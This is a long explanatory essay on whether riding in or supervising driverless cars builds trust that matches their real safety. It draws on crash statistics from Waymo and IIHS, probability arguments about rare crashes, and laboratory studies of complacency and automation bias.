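# Does experience with driverless cars and service robots produce calibrated trust or complacency?

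## What calibrated trust and complacency mean

Trust in automation is the attitude people hold toward machines that act on their behalf. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined it for more than fifty years, at first because of aircraft accidents in which crews relied too much on the autopilot. People without a pilot's training now encounter automated machines every day on ordinary streets, including driverless taxis, partly automated private cars and delivery robots. People who spend time with these machines usually come to trust them more, but it is unclear whether the added trust reflects how safe the machines are or only the lack of visible failures so far.

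Two men who fell asleep show what is at stake. The first, Ditto Kasendar, was going home from a birthday party in Los Angeles in 2025 in a driverless taxi run by Waymo. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports that he was still asleep in the car nearly an hour after the six-minute trip ended. A remote assistant called to him repeatedly through the car's speakers, got no response and dialled 911. He woke when firefighters opened the door.

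The other man, a 22-year-old from Sacramento, was at the wheel of a Tesla on Interstate 80 near Fairfield, California, on the night of 13 October 2026. The highway patrol had closed several lanes around an earlier crash. The Tesla sped past the flares and cones and hit the back of a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside, as KQED reported in *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*. The driver told officers he had been asleep with the car's Full Self-Driving feature on, but news accounts of the investigation disagreed about whether it was on, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Driver Said He Was Asleep Before I-80 Crash Injured Two Officers* (2026).

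If the Tesla driver's account is true, both he and Kasendar had left the driving to a machine, but only he was expected to watch the road. Tesla instructs drivers in its owner's manual to stay attentive and ready to take control, and the highway patrol says the feature does not change the driver's responsibility.

Neither case is isolated. Austin's emergency services counted 99 calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there, and only about 3% of such calls end with a trip to hospital. *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (Office of Raja Krishnamoorthi, 2026) cites an NBC News count of 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla. *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) describes one such driver, who was stopped by police in Ottawa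 in November 2026 and fined 490 Canadian dollars.

### Levels of automation and the three roles

The engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere a human could). Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road and steps in when needed. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system despite its name, and Land Line's *NHTSA investigates Tesla's Full Self-Driving feature* (2026) treats it as one. At Level 3, the car drives, but a person must take over on request. At Level 4, the car does all of the driving within set areas and conditions, "even if a human driver does not respond appropriately" when the system asks for help, according to the SAE wording reproduced in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*.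 Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4 cars.

The levels differ in how they divide the work of driving between the person and the system, and a person's conduct does not change that division. The standard, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, defines a role by what the system's design calls for from each party. A driver who stops watching the road is neglecting the role of driver but still has it. A Level 2 car therefore does not become a Level 4 car when the driver falls asleep, even if it drives the next ten miles without trouble. At Level 4, a person in the car who switches the system on becomes a passenger, according to the role table in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*.

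People meet these machines in three roles. The passenger rides and has nothing to monitor. The supervisor sits at the controls of a partly automated car and must watch it and intervene when needed. The bystander is a pedestrian, cyclist or other driver who shares the street or pavement with the machine and usually never chose to deal with it. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) similarly distinguishes passengers in a driverless service, who can state a destination and answer questions without having to be ready to take control, from people outside the car, who often have no established relationship with the system.

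People in each role also learn different things about the machine. A supervisor who takes the wheel to stop the car drifting into a barrier learns something about how it fails. A passenger mostly learns whether the ride was smooth, and a bystander sees the car for a few seconds at a crossing.

Two of the roles can be present in the same car. Electrek (2025) reported on a San Francisco ride in which a paying customer sat in a Tesla robotaxi that still had a safety driver, an employee whose job was to supervise. The customer said the safety driver fell asleep at least three times and woke each time to the car's alarm. The customer had used the service before and had felt safer in it than in an ordinary ride-hail car, presumably in part because a human supervisor had stayed awake on the earlier trips.

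### Trust and reliance

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Trust in automation*, a review by the engineers John Lee and Katrina See (2004). Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does, such as getting into the car, looking away from the road, or stepping off the kerb in front of the car. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. A driver may trust lane-keeping and never switch it on because the trip is too short to bother.

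Trust and behaviour are too loosely linked for anyone to infer one from the other. Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, describes the correlation between them as positive but often low. People who trust a machine may still do the task by hand because they enjoy it, and people who distrust it may use it because they have too much to do or their employer insists. Eric Secrist, a full-time Uber driver in Wyoming, told Cowboy State Daily for *Reports Of Tesla Driver Blissfully Asleep While Driving On I-70 In Colorado* (2026) that he had dozed off with Full Self-Driving on during long drives home, when he was tired. This reliance is dangerous, but it may owe more to fatigue than to his opinion of the car.

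Questionnaires can mislead in the other direction, by making attentive people look complacent. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a "complacency" scale, a measure of their general readiness to trust automation, caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. A survey in which riders report more trust after a month of robotaxi trips therefore measures their attitudes, not whether they have become careless.

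### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is the fit between trust and what the machine can do. Lee and See draw it as a graph with the machine's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. Trust matches capability on the diagonal. The area above the diagonal is overtrust, and the area below it is what they call distrust and other writers call undertrust. Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, take calibrated trust to be an exact match between a user's trust and the system's objective capabilities and actual performance.

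Overtrust leads to misuse, which means relying on a machine in situations it can't handle. When the navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Undertrust leads to disuse, as when operators at some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

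The graph is hard to apply in practice because researchers measure trust on rating scales and safety in crashes per million miles, and there is no way to convert one into the other. If a rider rates their trust in a robotaxi at six out of seven, that rating alone doesn't show whether it falls above or below the diagonal.

*Resolution*, a related concept in Lee and See's account, is easier to work with because it concerns differences. It describes how much trust changes as capability changes, so it is poor when a wide range of capability produces nearly the same trust. If one fleet crashes ten times as often as another but riders rate their trust in the two at 6.1 and 6.0, resolution is very poor, whatever the right ratings would have been.

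*Specificity* concerns what the trust attaches to. A person whose trust has high functional specificity trusts each function as much as it deserves. Kasendar said that the response to his nap had made him even more likely to use Waymo, which he already rode four or five times a week. He had learned that the company's staff notice an unresponsive passenger and send help. That has no bearing on how the car handles a child running into the road, so it would not justify greater confidence in the driving.

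Temporal specificity applies the same idea to moments and conditions. Trust is temporally specific if it drops when fog or traffic cones appear, because the machine is less capable in those conditions. A driver who became confident over hundreds of hours on open motorway should be much less confident at a lane closure at midnight.

Lee and See also distinguish three kinds of information on which people can base trust: *performance* (what the machine does and has done), *process* (how it works), and *purpose* (what its designers built it for). Ordinary experience supplies almost only performance information, and only from the small sample that one person witnesses.

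### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency is watching an automated system less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. According to Wickens, people look less at the process a machine is handling as automation increases, and then do not notice when it fails. Watching less may be a sensible response to a dependable machine, so the definition depends on how much watching is warranted. A supervisor who stops watching and arrives safely has still been complacent if the chance of failure and the harm it could do called for more attention.

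The term "complacency" fits supervisors best because they are assigned to monitor the system, whereas a passenger who sleeps in a robotaxi neglects no such duty. Passengers can still overtrust by riding in a car that is more dangerous than they believe, and so can bystanders who cross in front of a robot because they assume it will stop. Their error is accepting a risk they would have refused if they had known how large it was.

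Automation bias is a related failure, in which a person follows a system's wrong advice or misses a problem because the system did not flag it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes users who defer to a system's output even when contrary evidence is available. For example, a driver might change lanes without checking the mirror because the dashboard wrongly shows a clear gap, or overlook a cyclist because no warning sounded.

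### Would a worse system have earned less trust?

Suppose now that people ride in a driverless car for a month and trust it more at the end. The car is in fact safe. It is tempting to conclude that experience has taught them the truth, but the rise alone cannot support that conclusion. What matters is a comparison with something that did not happen: **a rise in trust shows calibration only if a less safe system would have produced a smaller rise.**

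Suppose 100 people spend a month in a safe driverless car, and another 100 spend a month in an unsafe one that looks and feels the same. Researchers then count the people in each group whose trust went up.

| | Trust rises | Trust does not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Safe car | 80 | 20 |
| Unsafe car | 80 | 20 |

In the top row, 80 out of 100 people came to trust the safe car. In the bottom row, just as many came to trust the unsafe car, so the riders were responding to something the two cars had in common, such as a smooth ride or the wearing off of novelty. If the bottom row were 30 and 70 instead, the riders' trust would depend on safety. The top row is the same in both cases, so a researcher who studies only the safe car can't tell which case is real, however carefully they measure trust.

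Other people's trust can tell an outsider which car is safe only if riders trust the two cars at different rates. If 80 percent of riders come to trust the safe car and 80 percent come to trust the less safe one, hearing that a rider trusts a car is no evidence about which car it was. If the figures are 80 and 30 percent, a rider is about 2.7 times as likely to come to trust the safe car, so the rider's trust is evidence that the car was the safe one.

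Calibrated trust must pass this test and also be at the right level. In the 80-and-30 case, 30 people still came away trusting an unsafe car more than before, and some of them may now trust it far too much. But the right level is not enough by itself, because trust that would have been the same for a worse machine is right only by chance.

The distinction matters most when people are too afraid. More than 60% of Americans are afraid of self-driving vehicles, according to a survey by the motoring organisation AAA that Land Line cites. Someone might believe that a robotaxi is ten times as dangerous as an ordinary taxi when the two are about equally dangerous, and then decide after ten uneventful rides that they are equal. The new belief is true and does some good, since a frightened person may otherwise refuse a service that would have been useful to them. But this person's trust is still not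 calibrated, because ten rides in a car that really was ten times as dangerous would very probably have been uneventful too, and would have led to the same belief.

The difference shows up when the machine changes. If a software update makes the car worse at handling roadworks, a person whose trust depends on its safety will become warier, provided they get some sign of the decline. Someone whose trust grew out of pleasant rides will keep trusting the car as long as the rides stay pleasant.

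## What one person's rides can reveal about rare crashes

The example above used invented numbers for the safe and unsafe cars. Real crash records imply that a year of uneventful rides should change a rider's mind about a driverless car very little. Injury crashes are rare even among human drivers, so nearly every rider would get through a year without one whether the car was good, mediocre or fairly dangerous.

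### The safety record so far

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes per million miles that injured anyone, inside or outside the car, regardless of fault. It estimates that human drivers in the same areas have 3.77. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the rates are about 0.01 and 0.21. Over those miles, Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, compared with an estimated 1,020 for human drivers, and about three serious crashes, compared with an estimated 58.

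Waymo calculated these figures itself, from crash reports that it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal records for 2021 to 2024. They removed many duplicates, as well as scrapes in car parks and crashes of cars under manual control, which left 736 crashes. They read the written account of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, 64 of which involved a Waymo with no human driver.

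Waymo's cars covered about 50 million driverless miles in that period and had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

Austin was the exception, with a Waymo rate 3% above the human one, but that figure comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one crash fewer, Waymo would have been 48% below human drivers, and with one more it would have been 55% above them. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and, based on its own data, reports an injury crash rate there 84% below its human benchmark. Half a million miles was not enough to tell whether Waymo was safer than human drivers, and few riders will travel that far in a lifetime.

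The two analyses use different crash rates for human drivers. Waymo's benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.49. Waymo raises its benchmark to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police, and it gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues used unadjusted police reports from whole urban areas. Their rate for Waymo's cars is also lower, at 0.28, partly because they excluded minor incidents. Both the human and Waymo rates differ by more than a factor of two between the analyses, but in each analysis Waymo's rate is a little over 80% lower than the human rate, which is a good reason to believe the comparison. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmark would fall to about 2.6 and the gap to about 74%. Waymo makes no such allowance for serious injuries, where the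 gap is 95%.

Empty cars also lower the injury figures because they have no occupants to hurt. About half of the driverless Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes had no one aboard. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in severity between driverless and human crashes across all operators. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle are also 82% rarer than with human drivers. That resolves most of the concern about the comparison with human drivers, but it doesn't give the injury rate for miles with a passenger aboard, which is probably higher than the fleet's average.

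None of these figures covers freeways. Both human benchmarks exclude them, Waymo has driven few miles on them, and California barred Waymo's cars from them in November 2026, as the Center for Auto Safety's *Autonomously Unsafe?* (2026) notes.

The figures also cover only one company. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. Without that mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate from other companies' crash reports.

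### A year without a crash

If crashes happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is exp(−λn). For a rider who covers 1,000 miles a year, or about 20 miles a week, the chance of a year without an injury crash is exp(−0.00067), or 99.93%, at Waymo's rate and exp(−0.00377), or 99.62%, at the human rate.

Suppose the rider is unsure whether the car is as safe as Waymo's record suggests or only as safe as a human driver. A safe year is only 1.003 times as likely in the safer car as in the other. A rider who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should end that year believing there is a 50.08% chance that the car is the safer one. After forty safe years, the factor would be about 1.13.

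| Injury crashes per million miles | Chance of a 1,000-mile year without one |
|---|---|
| 0.67 (Waymo) | 99.9% |
| 3.77 (human benchmark) | 99.6% |
| 6.7 (ten times Waymo) | 99.3% |
| 67 (a hundred times Waymo) | 94% |
| 670 (a thousand times Waymo) | 51% |

A driverless car with 100 times Waymo's rate of injury crashes would have them about 18 times as often as human drivers do, and no competent regulator would leave it on the road. Yet 94 out of 100 of its regular riders would finish the year without being in an injury crash.

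The exact rates hardly matter. With Teoh and colleagues' lower rates, the factor falls from 1.003 to 1.001. The result also doesn't depend on a psychological tendency to underweight rare events, because a perfectly rational rider would learn just as little.

A rider who has an injury crash learns more, because such a crash is 5.6 times as likely at the human rate as at Waymo's. But very few riders ever get that evidence. If 100,000 people each rode 1,000 miles in a year, about 67 would have an injury crash at Waymo's rate and about 376 at the human rate. At either rate, more than 99,600 would have no injury crash, and they would be reassured if they judged only by their own rides.

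Personal experience can reveal a very unsafe car. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. A rider in such a car would have only a 5% chance of going a year without a crash.

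### How many miles it would take

The same formula gives the distance a car must travel without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its crash rate is below the human rate, λ. A car with the human rate must have at most a 5% chance of going n miles without such a crash, so exp(−λn) must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives λn ≥ 2.996, so the required distance is about 3/λ miles. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety researchers use it when a side effect has never appeared in a trial. If none of n patients had the side effect, the upper limit on its risk is about 3/n.

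| Outcome | Human rate | Miles needed with none | Time for one rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | 3.77 per million miles | 795,000 | 795 years |
| Serious-injury crash | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million | 14,000 years |
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million | 275,000 years |

The figures for deaths come from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. They calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Their figure for injuries was 3.9 million miles, compared with 795,000 in the table. It was higher because they used the national rate of reported injuries on all roads, which is much lower than Waymo's estimate for the city streets it serves.

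These distances are minimums because they assume no crashes. Even a car as safe as Waymo's would have about a 41% chance of an injury crash before it reached 795,000 miles. Real tests therefore have to count crashes and compare the rate with that of human drivers, which takes more miles when the two rates are close. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if driverless cars killed people 20% less often than human drivers, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference, which is about 40 times Waymo's total.

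Waymo's cars have now driven close to 275 million miles, but the company says that is still too few to judge deaths separately. At the national rate, human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance, so even zero deaths would barely be enough to show that Waymo's rate is lower.

Assessors can combine test miles with prior knowledge, such as proof that a simple backup system will bring the car to a safe stop. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) calculated how much difference this knowledge makes. They assumed that an assessor has some confidence, before any road test, that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, and they used the least favourable beliefs consistent with that. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the cars are this safe needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95%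 confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers, while one who starts out 10% sure needs 476 million.

Someone's initial beliefs can change the distance about sevenfold, but even the shorter distance would take 69,000 years to ride. A year of riding should therefore barely change a rider's view of how often the car will kill someone.

### Hard braking, hesitation and wrong turns

Riders also notice when the car brakes hard, hesitates at a junction or takes a wrong turn, and some of these things happen often enough for one person to count. Using data from cars running Google's navigation software, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) found in *From Lagging to Leading* that drivers on local roads in California braked hard about 30 times per 1,000 miles. Police-reported crashes on the same roads were about 4,000 times rarer.

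This could let the rider judge the car's safety. Suppose a safe driverless car brakes hard 30 times in a year of riding and a dangerous one 60 times. If each event is independent, a rider who counts 30 has evidence of about 10,000 to 1 that the car is the safe one, compared with 1.003 to 1 from the absence of an injury crash. The objection therefore depends on whether dangerous cars brake hard more often than safe ones.

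Li and colleagues found that roads with more hard braking had more crashes, both in California and in Virginia, after they allowed for road type and features such as ramps. At one California merge between two busy freeways, drivers braked hard more than 70 times as often as the state's freeway average, and police had recorded over 80 crashes in ten years. But the study compares roads with ordinary human traffic, so it shows that a bad merge is dangerous for everyone who uses it, not that a car that brakes hard is dangerous. The strength of the link also varied, with a coefficient for hard braking more than ten times larger in Virginia than in California.

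Li and colleagues note that an event used as a proxy for crashes should have similar causes and should become more or less frequent as crashes do. Hard braking by a driverless car may not meet the first condition, because the car brakes hard when it has detected something. If it fails to detect a pedestrian, it may not brake at all, and the passenger will have a smooth ride until the impact. A car that is worse at detecting hazards could therefore feel calmer to ride in than one that is better at it.

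Unnecessary braking might still cause the driver behind to run into the car. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead only about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common. Jang saw no sign in the federal reports that abrupt braking explains this, but the check was indirect. A passenger can hardly judge this risk from the ride, since much of it depends on the driver behind.

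Near misses are also hard to interpret. Engineers often measure them by time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), there is no agreed threshold for danger except at very low values, and many encounters with a time to collision under 1.5 seconds end safely.

Test drivers' interventions are also a poor guide to a car's safety, because fewer interventions can mean either a better car or a more complacent driver. Zhao and colleagues call it wrong, and potentially dangerous, to treat a falling number of interventions as proof of safety.

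Some mistakes are better evidence of crash risk than others. A wrong turn mostly reflects a fault in choosing a route, which has little to do with whether the car will detect a cyclist. Running a red light would cause a crash if there were cross traffic, so seeing it happen can justify a large drop in trust. Never seeing it happen can't justify a similar rise, because if a car ran a red light once every 3,000 miles, about 72% of people who rode 1,000 miles in it would never see it do so.

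### What pooled records supply

Evidence that is negligible from one rider becomes strong when combined across many. If 1,000 people each ride 1,000 miles and none of them has an injury crash, their individual factors of 1.003 multiply to about 22 in favour of the safer car. This works only if the count includes every rider. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglary. If 99% of a city's people report that they had no burglaries, burglary there must be rare, but the same report from only 10% leaves much more room for doubt. A thousand positive reviews are closer to the 10% case, because they may leave out the riders who crashed.

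A fleet's record can come close to a full count because companies must report their crashes and can log every mile. It also grows quickly. Waymo had disclosed 170.7 million driverless miles through December 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so the fleet added more than 90 million in the next six months. RAND's imaginary test fleet would have needed four years to drive that far. Insurance claims are another pooled record, though people report crashes differently to insurers than to police. In 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers.

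Researchers can also divide a large record into parts. Waymo's figures show 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end ones. A rider can't usefully divide their own trips this way, because the rule of three applies separately to each condition. Someone who has ridden 1,000 miles, 50 of them in heavy rain, has only 50 miles of evidence about heavy rain.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who writes about the safety of driverless cars, warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety specialists, that net failure rates can conceal "risk hot-spots" such as negligent driving in particular situations. Waymo's page gives figures for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, so the complaint, repeated by the Center for Auto Safety, that its statistics omit them is wrong. Another complaint the Center repeats, that the statistics rely on outdated versions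 of the system, has some merit, because Waymo pools all its software and hardware releases, and an update can make earlier miles a poor guide to the current car.

Even so, a decline in safety would show up in a fleet's crash records far sooner than in one person's rides. At its pace of driving in early 2026, Waymo would expect two or three injury crashes a week. If a software update doubled that rate, the company would probably see the increase in its own crash count within about two months.

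Outsiders would find it harder to monitor crashes. IIHS president Harkey said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present federal system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". NHTSA set up that system mainly to find defects and enforce recalls. Teoh and colleagues had to remove duplicates by hand and work from accounts that the companies had written and partly blacked out. They call this method unsustainable as fleets grow. Jang used a language model to sort the accounts and found that they often leave out important facts. In 46% of the crashes where the federal form named a police agency, the company's account didn't mention the police.

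Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to keep one clear record per crash and to make every operator report its mileage by month and place. Until it does, passengers in other companies' robotaxis have little evidence to judge by except their own rides.

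## Laboratory experiments on repeated safe experience

A perfectly rational rider would learn almost nothing about crash risk from a year of safe rides. Psychologists have tested how real people respond to long runs of safe outcomes, using experiments in which they set the true risk and can check whether behaviour fits it. In some experiments, people choose between a safe option and a risky one, much as a passenger decides whether to ride or a pedestrian decides whether to step off the kerb. In others, people supervise a machine that rarely fails.

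### Stated odds and experienced odds

People tend to give a rare event too much weight in their choices when they are told its odds, and too little when they learn the odds from their own trials. Psychologists call this the description–experience gap. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) demonstrated it with 100 students at the Technion, a university in Haifa. Half read a description of each pair of options, such as a sure loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. The other half saw two unmarked buttons, one for each option. Each press showed an outcome drawn at random from that option, and the students could press as often as they liked before making a single choice for real money.

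The gamble in that example loses 3.2 points on average, slightly worse than the other option. Only 36% of the students who read the odds chose it, compared with 72% of those who had pressed the buttons. Experience had the opposite effect when the options were a sure gain of 3 and a 10% chance of winning 32. In that case, 48% of the students who read the odds gambled, but only 20% of those who had pressed the buttons did. In both cases, the people with experience acted as if the rare outcome hardly counted.

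Hertwig and colleagues suggest that this is one reason doctors and parents disagree about vaccines. A parent reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine, while the doctor has given it to many children and has probably never seen such a seizure.

Feedback can also change the choices of people who already know the odds. *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* (Erev, 2024) reports an experiment in which people chose 25 times between a sure loss of 1 shekel and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. The two options cost the same on average. For the first five choices, participants saw no results and chose the sure loss 51% of the time. After each later choice, they saw the results of both options. After five rounds of feedback, they took the gamble 65% of the time. The chance of five rounds passing without the 20-shekel loss is 0.95⁵,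 or 77%, so most of them had not yet seen the gamble lose.

Something similar happens with precautions in daily life. In the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars in Israel paid extra for a radio with a detachable front panel, which makes the radio less attractive to thieves. After only two weeks, most had stopped detaching it, according to a 2006 study by Yechiam and colleagues described in *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions* (Plonsky, Roth and Erev, 2021). The buyers knew about theft when they paid for the panel and learned very little more about it from two weeks without one, but they did learn how tedious it is to carry the panel around. We can't judge whether they were wrong to stop without knowing the theft rate.

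### Small samples and underweighting beyond them

Simple probability explains part of the gap. If an event has probability p on each trial, the chance of not seeing it in k trials is (1 − p)ᵏ. This chance is above one half when k is less than log 0.5 / log(1 − p), or 13 trials or fewer for a 1-in-20 event. The Technion students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per problem, about seven times for each option, and on average 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its true probability.

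The outcomes the students saw made a large difference to their choices. In the problem with a 10% chance of losing 32, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected chose the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected.

In 2006 Fox and Hadar argued that such sampling error explained the results of Hertwig and colleagues. If so, the gap should vanish once people have seen the rare event as often as it really happens. Barron and Ursino (2013) tested this in two experiments in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*. In one, students in Boston chose between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one. Some read the odds. Others drew all 100 balls from each of two boxes, which gave them complete information, and most of them kept a written tally. Those who drew the balls still chose the unlikely prize only 38% of the time, compared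 with 56% for those who read the odds.

In the other experiment, 24 Technion students chose 100 times between a sure loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20, so the average loss was again the same for both options. Every student faced the same sequence of outcomes, with exactly 15 large losses, and saw the results of both options after each round. They took the gamble 74% of the time, and 80% in the second half.

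During that second half, Barron and Ursino also asked the students after each choice how likely the large loss was on the next round. The average estimate was 27%, although the loss had come up only about 16% of the time. Fifteen of the 24 students overestimated the danger but still gave it too little weight in their choices.

The sample is small, and Barron and Ursino have no clear explanation for the result, but it suggests that complacency is hard to measure with a questionnaire. A rider could overstate the chance of a crash in a survey and still behave as if one will never happen. Plonsky and colleagues mention workers who likewise overestimate a danger but skip their protective gear.

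A bad outcome doesn't always make people cautious straight away. Hertwig and colleagues found that the second half of the outcomes a student saw predicted the final choice better than the first half (75% against 59%), which suggests that recent events count for more. But Erev describes experiments with many repeated choices in which people were least likely to avoid the gamble three rounds after a rare loss, and most likely to avoid it 11 to 16 rounds after. His explanation is that people look back for moments that resemble the present one. Few past moments resemble the aftermath of a rare loss, so people decide based on very few cases, most of which turned out well.

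How far these results apply to driverless cars depends on which cause produces them. The rare events in these experiments usually had a probability between 2% and 20% per trial, thousands of times higher than the chance of an injury crash on a single short ride. At crash rates this low, small samples must be the main cause, because almost no rider remembers a crash that they could underweight. The evidence is also weaker for people who only watch. Barron and Ursino cite a 2008 study by Rakow, Demes and Newell in which the underweighting disappeared when people watched the outcomes passively instead of choosing what to sample. A pedestrian who sees robotaxis go by might therefore learn differently than a customer who orders them.

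### Watching a machine that rarely fails

A supervisor has to notice the machine's failures as well as decide whether to use it. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation can make people worse at noticing failures. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems, and they had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The share of malfunctions that the routine caught stayed either high or low for some people and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

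After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. This lapse is hard to explain as a sensible response to a good machine, because the constant condition included a routine that was consistently poor. The task itself was not too difficult, since people caught failures very efficiently when they only had to monitor the systems, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

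Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute these results to how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one, and people shift their attention to the tasks that seem to need it. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. That is unsurprising if the practice consists mostly of watching the machine work, because people then get more of the experience that drew their attention away.

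The effect of lost attention appears when the automation first fails. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) had people run a simulated industrial process with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. The aid was right for several trials, and people who had it worked faster and more accurately than people without it. Then, without warning, it gave either no advice or wrong advice. People who got no advice took longer and lost some accuracy, while those who got wrong advice lost far more accuracy.

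Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) ran a similar experiment in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* and looked at what people do just before such an error. Their 56 engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. Three groups had an aid that diagnosed faults, and the fourth worked without one. The first time the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, up to half of the aided students accepted it. In the group without the aid, 93% identified the same fault correctly.

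Of the 18 students who accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis, seven had skipped part of the check. The other 11 opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, but followed it anyway. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down sharply. Manzey and colleagues suspected that many of the 11 had looked at the numbers without taking them in. Their second experiment supported this as one source of the error, alongside incomplete checking and a decision to trust the aid over the readings. A camera that checks whether a driver's eyes are on the road could miss the same kind of lapse.

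### When watching less is the right response

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to the way researchers use the word "complacency". In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they write that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". Someone with several jobs to do should look less often at the one that rarely goes wrong, and will then sometimes miss a failure. Researchers therefore need a standard of ideal monitoring to show that the person was watching too little, because a miss alone doesn't show it.

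A simple model gives the best interval between checks. Suppose a machine develops a fault once every 1,000 minutes on average, the operator loses 20 points a minute until they notice it, and each check takes away 1 point of work on something else. An operator who checks every T minutes loses 1/T points a minute to checking. Faults go unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average, which adds a loss of 0.001 × 20 × T/2, or 0.01T, points a minute. The total loss is lowest at T = 10. For a machine that is 100 times more reliable, the loss from faults falls to 0.0001T and the best interval is 100 minutes.

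| Cost in points per minute | Check every 10 minutes | Check every 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Fault every 1,000 minutes | 0.20 | 1.01 |
| Fault every 100,000 minutes | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Checking every 100 minutes is the best policy for the more reliable machine, even though a fault will go unnoticed for 50 minutes on average and an investigator might call the operator complacent. Checking ten times as often would make the combined loss from checks and unnoticed faults five times as large. With the less reliable machine, checking only every 100 minutes would be a serious mistake. A hundredfold improvement in reliability justifies only a tenfold reduction in checking.

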